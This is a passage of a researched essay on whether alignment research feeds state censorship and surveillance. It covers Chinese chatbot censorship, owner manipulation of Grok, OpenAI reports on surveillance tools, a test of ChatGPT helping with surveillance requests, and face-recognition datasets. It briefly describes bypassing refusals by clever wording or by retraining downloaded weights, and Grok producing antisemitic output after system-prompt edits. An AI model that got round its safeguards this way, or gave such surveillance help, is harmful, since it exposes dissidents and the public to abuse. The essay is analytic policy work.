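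Censorship by this kind of training is easier to bypass than censorship by filtering, because the model may still contain the forbidden information. A user may be able to extract it with a cleverly worded request, and anyone who can download the parameters can train the refusals away.

### Controls at the time of use, and Grok

The easiest controls to add don't change the model. A company can place a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's message, or use a safety classifier to block the question or the answer. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught the text. Earlier controls had evidently failed to stop the model from writing it.

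Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private owner is Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, including some about left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone soon changed. Grok also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The changes apparently came from edits to the system prompt. One new instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", led Grok to praise Hitler and produce antisemitic answers.

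Withholding alignment research would have done almost nothing to prevent this, because Musk's company needed only access to its own chatbot and a few sentences of instructions. But the episode supports Ball and Hackemann's argument in another way. People noticed the interference because it was clumsy, and alignment researchers are trying to make such control more precise. With better methods, an owner could shift a chatbot's answers on one subject without the embarrassing side effects, and users might never find out.

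The law may not do much to prevent chatbot manipulation either. Ball and Hackemann think that the US constitution would probably stop the government from imposing censorship on chatbots, but that the First Amendment might partly protect an owner who manipulates one.

### Why they would not stop alignment research

Someone who accepts all this might conclude that alignment research should stop. Ball and Hackemann consider a libertarian version of that view. Adults can write a dangerous pamphlet in Microsoft Word without anyone expecting Microsoft to check it, so perhaps a chatbot shouldn't check either. On this view, jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards, help protect freedom, as do the private networks that people use to get past internet censorship.

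They reject a halt because poorly aligned systems also hurt people. They cite reported suicides after conversations with chatbots, and the help that a model without safeguards could give criminals and terrorists. The danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. These seem like good reasons. A halt would remove protections from every user, while governments could keep using the methods already published.

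The opposite objection is that the risk is exaggerated, because governments can censor AI without alignment by banning models outright, as China has in effect done with Western ones. But a ban deprives a country of the technology, while alignment offers a way to censor a model and still use it. Critics might also trust courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act to prevent abuse. Ball and Hackemann reply that this works only where the rule of law is strong and the state is able and willing to enforce it, and that many countries have no such laws.

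Their paper shows that censors use alignment methods, but it doesn't estimate how much weaker Chinese censorship would be if researchers had published less. The basic techniques have been public for years, and companies such as DeepSeek have capable researchers of their own. A new paper on more precise refusals might still save these companies some work.

Ball and Hackemann recommend more disclosure. They want companies to open their alignment methods to independent auditors, and researchers to build standard tests for the suppression of information. They also want many competing models, better public education, and more candid discussion of misuse in research papers' impact statements. Outsiders need published methods to build tests for suppression, and some have already used interpretability to find out what censored models conceal.

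### Surveillance projects in OpenAI's reports

All of this evidence concerns censorship or manipulation rather than surveillance. Some of the most detailed accounts of surveillance projects come from OpenAI, which sometimes describes what banned users were doing.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote sales material for a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to that material, the tool would search posts on platforms such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and send its findings to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that findings had already gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in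 the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

One account in the group used ChatGPT to fix the tool's code. The model most often named in the code was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the user ran through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. OpenAI found no sign that the tool itself ran on OpenAI's models, and could not tell whether anyone had used it.

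Later cases follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. This probe is a program that scans platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, and is unrelated to probes of a model's activations. Another user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". It would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when people on a list were travelling. Despite its name, the system would not need a language model, because it matches names in two databases.

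The most detailed case appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. The reports described over 100 tactics, and one mentioned 300 operators in a single province. They also referred to using AI to monitor and profile people. One monthly report claimed that local teams had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in images.

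OpenAI could not confirm the claim about those models, but it found online traces of some of the other operations, such as a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian that spread in 2023. Those traces make the user's account more believable, though a status report written for superiors may be exaggerated.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* described accounts whose users wrote in the terms used by China's public security system. The users asked for a concept for software that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

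OpenAI's evidence covers only what people do with ChatGPT, so it would miss a security service using its own engineers and models. OpenAI describes the 2025 cases as a limited snapshot, more consistent with individual users than with large-scale official adoption. The company also has an interest in contrasting Chinese AI with the "democratic AI" it promotes to the US government. But its reports repeatedly include details that weaken its own case, such as the lack of any evidence that a tool was in use, which makes them more credible.

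### What ChatGPT will help with

The users in OpenAI's reports mostly wanted plans, sales material and working code. Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Nicholas Vincent tested how readily ChatGPT provides such help. They wrote 55 plain requests for surveillance-related tasks, based on earlier research and on accounts of real systems. They entered each request once on the public website, in a new session and without logging in, and read every answer themselves. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55, or 60%. An automatic classifier gave a figure of about 57%.

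ChatGPT helped with 6 of 7 requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but with only 2 of 7 about systems that would watch people with little human involvement. It also helped with only 4 of 11 requests about disinformation and censorship. Excluding those 11, it helped with 29 of the remaining 44 requests, or 66%.

Some requests resembled ordinary engineering tasks. ChatGPT outlined the equipment and software for recognising faces on 500 cameras in real time, and wrote code to find one person's face in a folder of photographs. Other requests looked less innocent. ChatGPT wrote a program to watch a Telegram group silently, map who was connected to whom, and rank the ten most influential accounts. When asked about profiling people's politics on a mass scale, it explained which features of their writing to use but declined to provide a working program.

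Hussain and Vincent stress that the 60% figure can't be generalised beyond these 55 requests. They didn't draw a representative sample, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model answers on the public site. Their scoring also measures whether ChatGPT gave substantive guidance, not how much more it would help a user than a search engine and a textbook. A national police force probably gains little from an outline of a camera network, since companies already sell complete networks, but a local official or a small contractor might gain more.

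Alignment research works against surveillance here, because safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse. Better methods could help ChatGPT distinguish a photographer sorting pictures from someone tracking protesters. They would help less against a tool like Qianyue, whose operator had an open-weight model and could train it not to refuse.

### What the systems in six countries are made of

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares AI systems that governments, armies and police forces have used in six countries. Its evidence comes from procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and investigative reports.

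| System | Where and what for | Known parts |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | US, tracking vehicles | Number-plate cameras in over 6,000 cities, with links to state and FBI databases |
| Live Facial Recognition vans | UK, identifying suspects | Cameras, face recognition and linked databases |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, welfare fraud | An algorithm that flags applications for benefits |
| Lavender | Israel, military targets in Gaza | Indicators such as frequent changes of phone or address, with links to other military systems |
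| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, policing | Cameras, biometric and medical records, location and phone data, simple rules |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, payments and later policing | Face recognition, with links to passport and public-service databases |

The Chinese platform's cameras feed algorithms that try to pick out Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people the system targets. But investigative reports indicate that simple rules, rather than a trained model, determine whom the authorities detain. The authorities have carried out mass detentions this way, though a better classifier might make their decisions more accurate.

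In several of the other systems, too, most of the harm came from the way people used them. Moscow introduced Sfera to let passengers pay with their faces, and by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Lavender reportedly had a 10% error rate, yet according to investigative reports, analysts spent only about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that it was a man. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested SlimmeCheck for bias, found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and shut it down. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled.

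Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can support authoritarian practices without highly capable models. The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, agrees that governments already have the technology they need, but gives language models a larger role. When Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the agency was collecting far more data than it could analyse. Despite spending billions of dollars, the clearest success it could show Congress was catching an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball argues that existing language models can do the analysis that the agency's staff could not, so the only remaining obstacles are policy and budgets.

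He presents his scenario of US agencies using AI to break up protests as hypothetical, but his argument about analysis is convincing. Police could already photograph a crowd or buy a million posts, but reading all the posts used to take a large staff. A general language model can now do much of that work.

### Published research or general tools

Chinese censorship draws on alignment methods. The national standard recommends or requires versions of safety fine-tuning, refusal sets and classifiers, all of which are common alignment techniques. The surveillance cases mostly involve cameras, face recognition, linked databases, simple rules and general language models. Neither OpenAI nor Sania and colleagues describe a system that uses a probe, a sparse autoencoder or any other interpretability tool.

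This is only weak evidence that no such system exists. Sania and colleagues found little public information about the models, training data and software behind any of the six systems except SlimmeCheck. They chose systems that were already well documented and did most of their research in mid-2025, so they could easily have missed newer or more secret ones. OpenAI saw fragments of code and sales material but had no access to the finished tools.

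These accounts contain no evidence either way on whether any security service has tried to read its citizens' messages with probes, or whether Chinese chatbot companies tell the police who asked the forbidden questions. The Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard, which shows that police researchers are familiar with methods for controlling chatbots, but not that they have adapted those methods to watch people.

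Alignment research probably does contribute to surveillance less directly. A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use for monitoring. Developers use the training methods described above, many of which come from alignment research, to make it follow instructions such as "find posts that call for a demonstration". If the operator of the Qianyue tool used the chat version of Llama, as seems likely, the tool depended on that research.

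But the operator didn't need to read any of the papers, because Meta had already applied the methods and released the trained model. In this case, releasing the model mattered far more than publishing the research. Restricting such releases would also hinder safety research. Cooney and colleagues, for example, needed 31 open-weight models to show how often lie detectors for AI fail.

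## Computer-vision papers and surveillance patents

Several of those state systems recognise faces, including the ones in British police vans and the Moscow metro. Facial recognition came out of computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Vision researchers have published openly for decades, so we can look back at who used their work.

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) traced computer-vision papers to patents. Nature published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. They conclude that the field is "a foundational layer for a paradigm of surveillance" rather than a neutral pursuit of knowledge. If they are right and alignment research resembles computer vision, alignment researchers have reason to worry about what they publish.

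### From papers to patents

Kalluri and colleagues used citations in patents to link more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 to more than 23,000 patents. The papers came from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's leading conference. The links came from an existing database. A manual check found that over 99% of them were correct, although the database missed about a fifth of the real citations.

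Six of the researchers then closely read 100 papers and 100 patents that cite them. For each document, they noted the most specific kind of human data the technology extracts.

| Most specific target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
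| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The top four rows add up to the study's best-known result, that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about humans. The 90% is a share of the papers cited by at least one patent, not of all vision research.

There were too many patents, 23,000, to read them all this way, so the researchers listed words that suggest surveillance and had a computer search for them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of these words, and more than 11,000 did.

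| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one citing patent | 664 | 2,327 |
| Share with at least one citing surveillance patent | 50% | 79% |
| Number with at least one citing surveillance patent | about 330 | about 1,840 |

The bottom row shows the fivefold rise that made the headlines. Patents cited 3.5 times as many papers, and the share of those papers linked to surveillance patents was 1.6 times as high. Even if that share had stayed at half, the number of papers linked to surveillance patents would have more than tripled.

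The papers' titles also changed. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, while "semantic", "action" and "person" were typical of the 2010s. This change supports the claim that the field turned towards people, without relying on the list of surveillance words.

### Which institutions, and which "objects"

Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, lists Microsoft as the institution that produced the most research of this kind, followed by Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The leading countries are the United States, China and Britain. The ranking counts papers, so it favours places that publish a lot.

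Kalluri and colleagues were more interested in whether a few bad actors were responsible. They looked at every institution, country and subfield with at least ten papers cited by patents. For 74% of the institutions, 83% of the countries and 69% of the subfields, most of those papers were cited by at least one surveillance patent. The subfields included some with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics.

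*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* also objects to how computer-vision papers write about people. One paper on human activity defines "objects" to include parts of the body. Another never mentions people in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure include "person", "people" and "person sitting". Co-author Myra Cheng argues in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier for researchers to ignore what their methods might do to people.

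Researchers may use the word "object" without meaning to hide that they study people. A general detector finds a person, a dog and a chair by the same procedure, so researchers need a single word for all three. Whatever the motive, someone who searches abstracts for research on people will miss these papers. Alignment research uses similar shorthand. A paper on "activation monitoring" can sound as if only the model is being monitored, even though the monitor classifies text that a user wrote.

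### What counts as surveillance

The preprint defines surveillance, at its most general, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. This covers both a shop that counts its customers and a police force that tracks protesters. The close reading included a method for matching a sketch of an object, such as an item of clothing, to a photograph, and another for identifying the objects in a scene, such as an office. The preprint classifies both as extracting human data.

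Pedestrian detection in a self-driving car also counts, although its purpose is to avoid killing people. Co-author Luca Soldaini told 404 Media that such a car still records passers-by without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage. That is a good reason to restrict how the footage is used, but a weaker argument about the research, because an ordinary dashboard camera would give the police much the same pictures.

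Kalluri and colleagues have a better defence of their broad definition. They looked for papers and patents that guaranteed people control over data about themselves, and found none among the 200. Some of the patents also explicitly described controlling people, including one that proposed automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico. Scholars of surveillance have long held that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid to speak.

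The word list is harder to defend. It contains "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "man", "hand", "office", "friend", "purchase", "recommend" and "ad". If the list is applied literally, a patent could qualify by containing the phrase "on the other hand". The researchers checked ten random patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. They describe their counts as lower bounds because, for some patents, their software could read only the abstract. But words this common must also have let in patents that have nothing to do with watching people. Part of the rise since the 1990s may only reflect that more patents of all kinds now mention a "social network".

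The way the study counts papers raises the figures further. A paper needs only one surveillance patent among all those that cite it. About 48% of the patents qualified, so if the words turned up independently in each patent, the chance that a paper with k citing patents would count is

1 − (1 − 0.48)^k

The chance that at least one citing patent contains one of the words is then 48% for a paper with one citing patent, 73% with two and 86% with three. A figure such as 79% could therefore arise in a field where half the patents contain one of the words and popular papers are each cited by several patents. The same objection applies to the "fieldwide norm" among institutions.

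### A narrower count

In Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, the surveillance share is far smaller. The three worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They had software identify the tasks named in the titles and abstracts of English-language papers, and counted six as surveillance:

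- recognising faces
- recognising the same person at different times and places
- recognising actions
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool face recognition

About 14,000 of the roughly 260,000 vision papers published between 2015 and 2019, or 5.5%, involved at least one of these tasks. The share hardly changed over the period. It would still have been below 7% if the count had included papers that mentioned general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety".

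The two studies are compatible. Kalluri and colleagues asked whether a technology could extract data about people, while CSET asked whether a paper was about one of a few tasks particularly useful for watching them. CSET also included papers that no patent cites. CSET's figure is closer to what most people would call surveillance research, although even these tasks have harmless uses, such as tagging friends in photographs.

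But the narrow count leaves out research that may matter more. About half of the vision papers from 2019 dealt with general tasks such as object detection. The most cited paper that year on recognising people across cameras tracked shoppers in a supermarket. Acharya and colleagues say its results suggest that most of the progress came from general improvements in training neural networks. Withholding papers labelled as surveillance would not have kept those improvements from the people who build tracking systems.

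Countries also rank differently in the two studies. Researchers in China produced 42% of the surveillance papers in CSET's count for 2019, while the United States leads in the patent study, which covers a single conference over three decades. Acharya and colleagues warn against inferring national capabilities from either kind of figure. A small country with good engineers, such as Singapore or Israel, can use research from elsewhere, and a government's capabilities also depend on its cameras, data and laws.

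### From a patent to a camera

Even a patent that describes surveillance in detail doesn't prove that anyone uses the invention, because a patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling something without requiring the owner to build it. The method also misses many surveillance tools, since a security service that develops one in secret has little reason to patent it.

A citation also doesn't show that the inventor needed the paper. Applicants cite earlier work to explain how their invention differs from it, and patent examiners add citations of their own. Suppose ten teams publish similar methods for finding people in video, and a patent cites one team's paper. If that team hadn't published, the inventor could have used one of the other nine methods. The study shows that vision research and surveillance patents are connected, but it doesn't measure counterfactual gain, which a decision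 about publication depends on.

The study's wording became more careful between preprint and publication. The preprint describes papers as "used in surveillance patents", while the Nature version, as quoted in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025), describes them as "linked to downstream surveillance-enabling patents". Some coverage was less careful. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reprints Nature's press release under a headline claiming that most vision research "is for spying on people", which neither version of the study shows.

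In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) looked for a connection through sponsorship instead. They argue that tracing research to particular products is often impossible without a whistleblower, because too little information is public. So they listed 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, and searched for evidence of military or surveillance work. They found military ties for 136 and surveillance ties for another 70, together 44% of the sponsors.

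A company chooses to sponsor a conference, so sponsorship is clearer evidence of interest than a citation. But a large company may sponsor a conference for reasons unrelated to its military contracts, and Garcia and Katirai acknowledge that their data shows correlation, not causation.

One of Garcia and Katirai's cases is a reason to doubt that good intentions are a safeguard. A 2020 conference hosted a competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour, which drew 151 participants. AnyVision, an Israeli company whose face-recognition systems operate across the occupied Palestinian territory, provided the prize money and labelled the images. Face recognition tends to make more mistakes on people who aren't white, so a company that monitors Palestinians benefits from a fairer system. Garcia and Katirai don't show that AnyVision used any of the entries, but it clearly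 had a reason to want them. A lie detector designed to keep AI honest could also attract surveillance companies.

### What the researchers ask of their field

Jathan Sadowski, who wrote a commentary that Nature published alongside the study, agreed that it reveals "an intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe reading the study in the first month of their graduate degrees, amid news of the military use of computer vision, and wondering whether their own research would make them complicit. Established researchers encouraged them to build more "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned them about being seen as "merely" the "ethics person".

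In Trinity College Dublin's account, Birhane suggests that vision researchers could refuse to work on surveillance, protest against such projects and get them cancelled, or study the ethics of their field. She doesn't suggest doing the same research and keeping the results secret. That makes sense if surveillance draws on the whole field, as the study argues, because withholding a few papers would then achieve very little. The study was possible only because the papers and patents were public.

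### Tracing alignment research

The comparison with alignment is limited because many vision researchers set out to detect people, while most alignment researchers study models. A pedestrian detector works on strangers in the street without any change of purpose. A probe that detects a chatbot's lies needs new labels before anyone can try it on human statements, and it may then detect something other than lying, as philosophybear's did.

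Some alignment work is closer to computer vision. The dashboard estimates a user's traits, Clio groups users' conversations, and the Gemini probes classify users' requests. These methods already take people's words as input, so a government with access to the conversations would need to adapt them much less. A study of alignment patents should separate such papers from those that only examine a model's behaviour.

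The citation data for such a study exists. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, linked 21,104 papers from three leading conferences on language technology to the US patents that cite them. A language model assigned each paper to one of 25 topics. Zhang then calculated

impact = (patent citations per paper on the topic) / (patent citations per paper overall)

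so that a topic with a score of 1 is average. Papers on language modelling had the highest score. Papers on ethics, bias and fairness had the lowest, although policy documents cited them more than any other topic. Interpretability was also more prominent than average in the media and in policy documents, but it isn't among the topics that Zhang names as popular with patents. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) uses citations and a survey to study the influence of interpretability within language research.

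Zhang's results are mildly reassuring, but they don't distinguish surveillance patents from patents on translation or search. The topic of interpretability also covers much more than probes, and much alignment research appears outside those conferences, on company websites and as preprints. A proper study would need to include that work, as well as a comparison group of other machine-learning papers from the same years, to show whether alignment papers attract more surveillance patents than the rest of the field.

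Someone would then have to read the patents. The word list from the vision study would be nearly useless, since almost any chatbot patent could contain words like "security" or "recommend". The reader could instead record whose text the system analyses, whether that person knows, and who receives the result.

A low result from such a count would mean little today, because a patent typically appears three to four years after the paper it cites, and much of the work on probes for language models dates from 2023 or later. Kalluri and colleagues left papers from 2018 and 2019 out of their comparison of decades because of this lag.

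When the patents do appear, it will be most useful to check whether the inventor relied on something only the alignment paper supplied. A patent might cite a recent paper on deception probes only for the idea of fitting a simple classifier to a network's activations, which is years older than the paper. A patent that used the paper's labelled data or trained detector would be much better evidence that publishing the paper had made a difference.

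## Face recognition datasets and studies published as warnings

A request to download a dataset is better evidence that someone needed published research than a patent that cites a computer-vision paper. The person asking wants the material itself, while an inventor may cite a paper without needing it. Police forces and surveillance companies have asked for large datasets released by face-recognition researchers. The researchers withdrew some of these datasets after protests, so we can check whether a release can be undone. Face-recognition researchers also published a famous study as a warning, as philosophybear later did with the lie-detection experiment. The study's history helps to show whether such warnings protect anyone.

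### Who took the data

Software that recognises faces learns from photographs labelled according to who is in them. Researchers have used the three collections below to train and test programs that recognise people or follow them between cameras.

| Dataset | Source | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | Microsoft | Over 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web |
| DukeMTMC | Duke University | Videos of people on the university's campus |
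| MegaFace | University of Washington | 4.75 million faces from the albums of 48,383 users of the photo site Flickr |

*MegaFace* (2021), by Adam Harvey, who investigates such datasets on the website Exposing.ai, reports that companies and government agencies downloaded the third dataset thousands of times. They included the arms maker Northrop Grumman, the CIA's investment arm In-Q-Tel and the Chinese surveillance company Megvii. Harvey also found requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces. A request shows interest in the data but doesn't prove that it ended up in a working system.

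Critics objected to how researchers had gathered the data. Microsoft didn't ask the people in its pictures for permission. The Duke team filmed outdoors and released the videos without protections, contrary to the university's research guidelines. In MegaFace, 69% of the photos carried licences that forbade commercial use. Critics also objected to what the data made possible, which would remain a concern even if everyone pictured had consented.

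Microsoft and Duke took their datasets down in 2019, after Harvey and the Financial Times publicised these problems. According to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, Microsoft acted within days of a report on companies' use of the data. Microsoft said that the site "was intended for academic purposes" and that the employee who ran it had left. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised. Harvey points out in BetaNews' *Microsoft takes down huge MS-Celeb-1M facial recognition database* that copies were already on other people's hard drives, and neither institution could recall them. The University of Washington likewise cannot recall the thousands of copies of MegaFace.

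### Use after the withdrawals

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined what the withdrawals of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC achieved. They reviewed 946 papers that cited either dataset or an older one, Labeled Faces in the Wild, and recorded which papers used the data, directly or through something derived from it. They also searched for surviving copies of the withdrawn datasets.

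| After the withdrawals | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | On two public archives | None found |
| Derived datasets still available | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | 0 |
| Papers from 2020 in the sample that used the data | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing the withdrawn datasets, so the full numbers for 2020 were probably around 270 and 365. We can't tell from these figures how many papers would have used the data without a withdrawal, and some of the 2020 papers were probably under way before it. Still, hundreds of research groups could get the data and kept using it.

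One reason was that neither institution clearly told them to. Microsoft later told a journalist that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over", without criticizing the data. The Duke apology included an explanation but was not issued through official channels.

The other reason was derived datasets. The Duke team built its dataset to test software that tracks people across several cameras. Someone else then cut out the individual figures, apparently automatically, to make DukeMTMC-ReID, which is used to test whether software can recognise the same person again. This version became far more popular than the original. In an earlier count, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers found 135 papers that had used the Duke data since its removal, at least 116 of them through derived datasets.

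Licences didn't stop the spread either. Microsoft allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories with models trained on it had licences that permitted commercial use. Duke's licence also banned commercial use, but that ban would not have covered a police force or an army, since government use is not "commercial".

The risks of releasing a dataset can grow after publication, as they did with Labeled Faces in the Wild. In 2010, three years after its release, the best software could tell whether two of its pictures showed the same person only 84.5% of the time, so hardly anyone could have built a product on that software. By 2021 the figure was 99.9%. Companies submitted 3 of the 38 results added to the dataset's website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. A collection of human lies might look equally harmless today, when lie detectors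 are right only about three-quarters of the time. Anyone who releases the merged corpus that Loconte and colleagues propose should assume that detection methods will improve and that the corpus can't be recalled.

Some evidence suggests that use eventually declines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the search used the dataset's name, so it could easily have missed projects that use a derived version under another name.

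Those versions are still in use. In *How Private is Private?* (October 2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues combined MS1MV2, a cleaned-up descendant of MS-Celeb-1M, with MegaFace and two other collections to test methods that disguise faces in photographs to protect people from surveillance. If everyone had stopped using the withdrawn pictures, the researchers would have lacked part of their data, and products trained on those pictures would have been harder to investigate.

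Withdrawing a dataset still makes sense for the people in it, because fewer strangers can then download photos of their faces. But it does very little to reduce a state's capabilities. A security service needs only one copy of the data, and it doesn't need to publish papers, so conferences can't pressure it as they could pressure academics.

### Papers on recognising Uyghurs

Critics of research on ethnic minorities wanted publishers to withdraw whole papers. In 2018 a Wiley journal published a study on telling Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart. The researchers had photographed 100 students from each group at a Chinese university for ethnic minorities. Their software was most accurate when it used the area around the eyes, nose and mouth. It was then right 78% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing.

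IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that Chinese police widely use software that alerts them when a camera films someone who looks Uyghur. Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and Hikvision have all offered such products. These companies have their own engineers and access to far more pictures, so a study of 300 posed portraits probably helped them little. But the study made recognizing ethnicity from faces academically respectable, and the university had obvious power over the students in the portraits.

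In September 2019 four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper. The Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* explains that they objected to how people were likely to use the technology, not to the paper's methods. Wiley replied that the article was about "a specific technology, not any application of that technology", and that face recognition benefits from research on people who aren't white.

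That defence is weak. Datasets with more varied faces can make ordinary face recognition fairer, but this study was about sorting people by ethnicity, and the researchers found that the facial areas they had identified were unsuitable for general face recognition. The only use they suggested was in anthropology.

The complaint made more progress once it focused on consent. In 2021 Curtin University in Australia found that one of the authors, who had worked there, had obtained neither informed consent nor the required ethical approval. The consent form didn't tell the students that the study would try to identify their ethnicity, and the Chinese university's approval letter was dated two months after the paper was submitted. Curtin called for a retraction. The author resigned during the investigation and took a post at a leading Chinese university.

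Wiley had already issued a formal warning to readers in 2020, and told IPVM that it was reviewing the matter again. *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), a corrected version of the warning, says that the authors dated the photographs to 2014, although pictures from the same collection had apparently appeared in work from 2010 and 2012. It doesn't address consent or purpose. The IEEE, a professional body that also publishes journals, did retract a related study, because the database of faces had been deleted and the authors hadn't answered its question about consent.

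Other publishers acted on similar grounds. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research* describes the 2021 retraction of two studies that tried to predict Uyghurs' facial features from their DNA. The authors included the chief forensic scientist of China's Ministry of Public Security, but the journals cited concerns about consent. Later that year, the journal Human Genetics retracted a study of DNA from nearly 38,000 men in China, also because of doubts about consent, as The Intercept (2021) reported. Two researchers who had tried to detect "criminal tendency" in faces withdrew their own article, and the only reason given in the retraction notice was the lack of ethics approval.

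Yves Moreau, an engineering professor in Belgium who campaigned for several of these retractions, questions the purpose of such research as well as its paperwork. He told IPVM that researchers had been "playing with fire in an arsenal", and asked whether anyone really needed models that track Tibetans and Uyghurs.

Publishers prefer to argue about consent because it is easier to check than purpose. An editor can ask for a consent form and check its date, but judging purpose means predicting what strangers will do and deciding which governments to distrust. A rule about consent can't settle Moreau's question, though, because another team could repeat the face study with proper forms and paid volunteers, and the police would find the result just as useful. Retracting a paper also doesn't stop people who have already read about the method from using it.

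### What journals and conferences changed

Publishers tightened their rules. By January 2020, Springer Nature was asking editors to take extra care with papers whose subjects might not have consented freely, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers urged to take stronger stance on Uighur persecution*. It also began to apply its editorial policies to conference proceedings, where much computer science research is published. Elsevier was developing fuller guidelines for research on face recognition. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, introduced broader-impact statements for papers and, in 2023, a code of ethics.

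Peng and colleagues wanted conferences to make researchers name every dataset they use, justify the choice and check whether its creators had withdrawn it. That check works only if creators say clearly what they have withdrawn and why, and *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found no standard process for doing so. In *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) note that ethics reviews and checklists now exist, but that it is unclear whether researchers manage their datasets consistently.

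Practice was still uneven in 2026. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new way to train face-recognition software, uses TinyFace as one of its tests. According to Harvey, other researchers made TinyFace from MegaFace to study recognition in low-resolution images such as CCTV footage.

In June 2026 the journal Scientific Reports retracted a paper on detecting strokes from photographs of faces. The journal could no longer verify the source of the pictures, which seemed to show identifiable people and came with no information on ethical oversight. It also removed the article's content to protect the privacy of the people pictured. But Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) found that at least two other papers published that year had used the same dataset.

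Researchers may soon be able to avoid the consent problem by using computer-generated faces. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that recognition software trained on such pictures now matches or beats software trained on some well-known collections of real ones. This helps people who don't want their photographs in a dataset, but it doesn't protect anyone from the resulting software. An army can use that software just as well as software trained on real photographs, and the Luxembourg Army paid for *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026).

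### Guessing sexual orientation from a photograph

Unlike most of the researchers behind these datasets and papers, Wang and Kosinski set out to alarm people. Their study, which appeared in 2017 and was published in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology in 2018, tested whether software could tell gay people from straight people by their faces.

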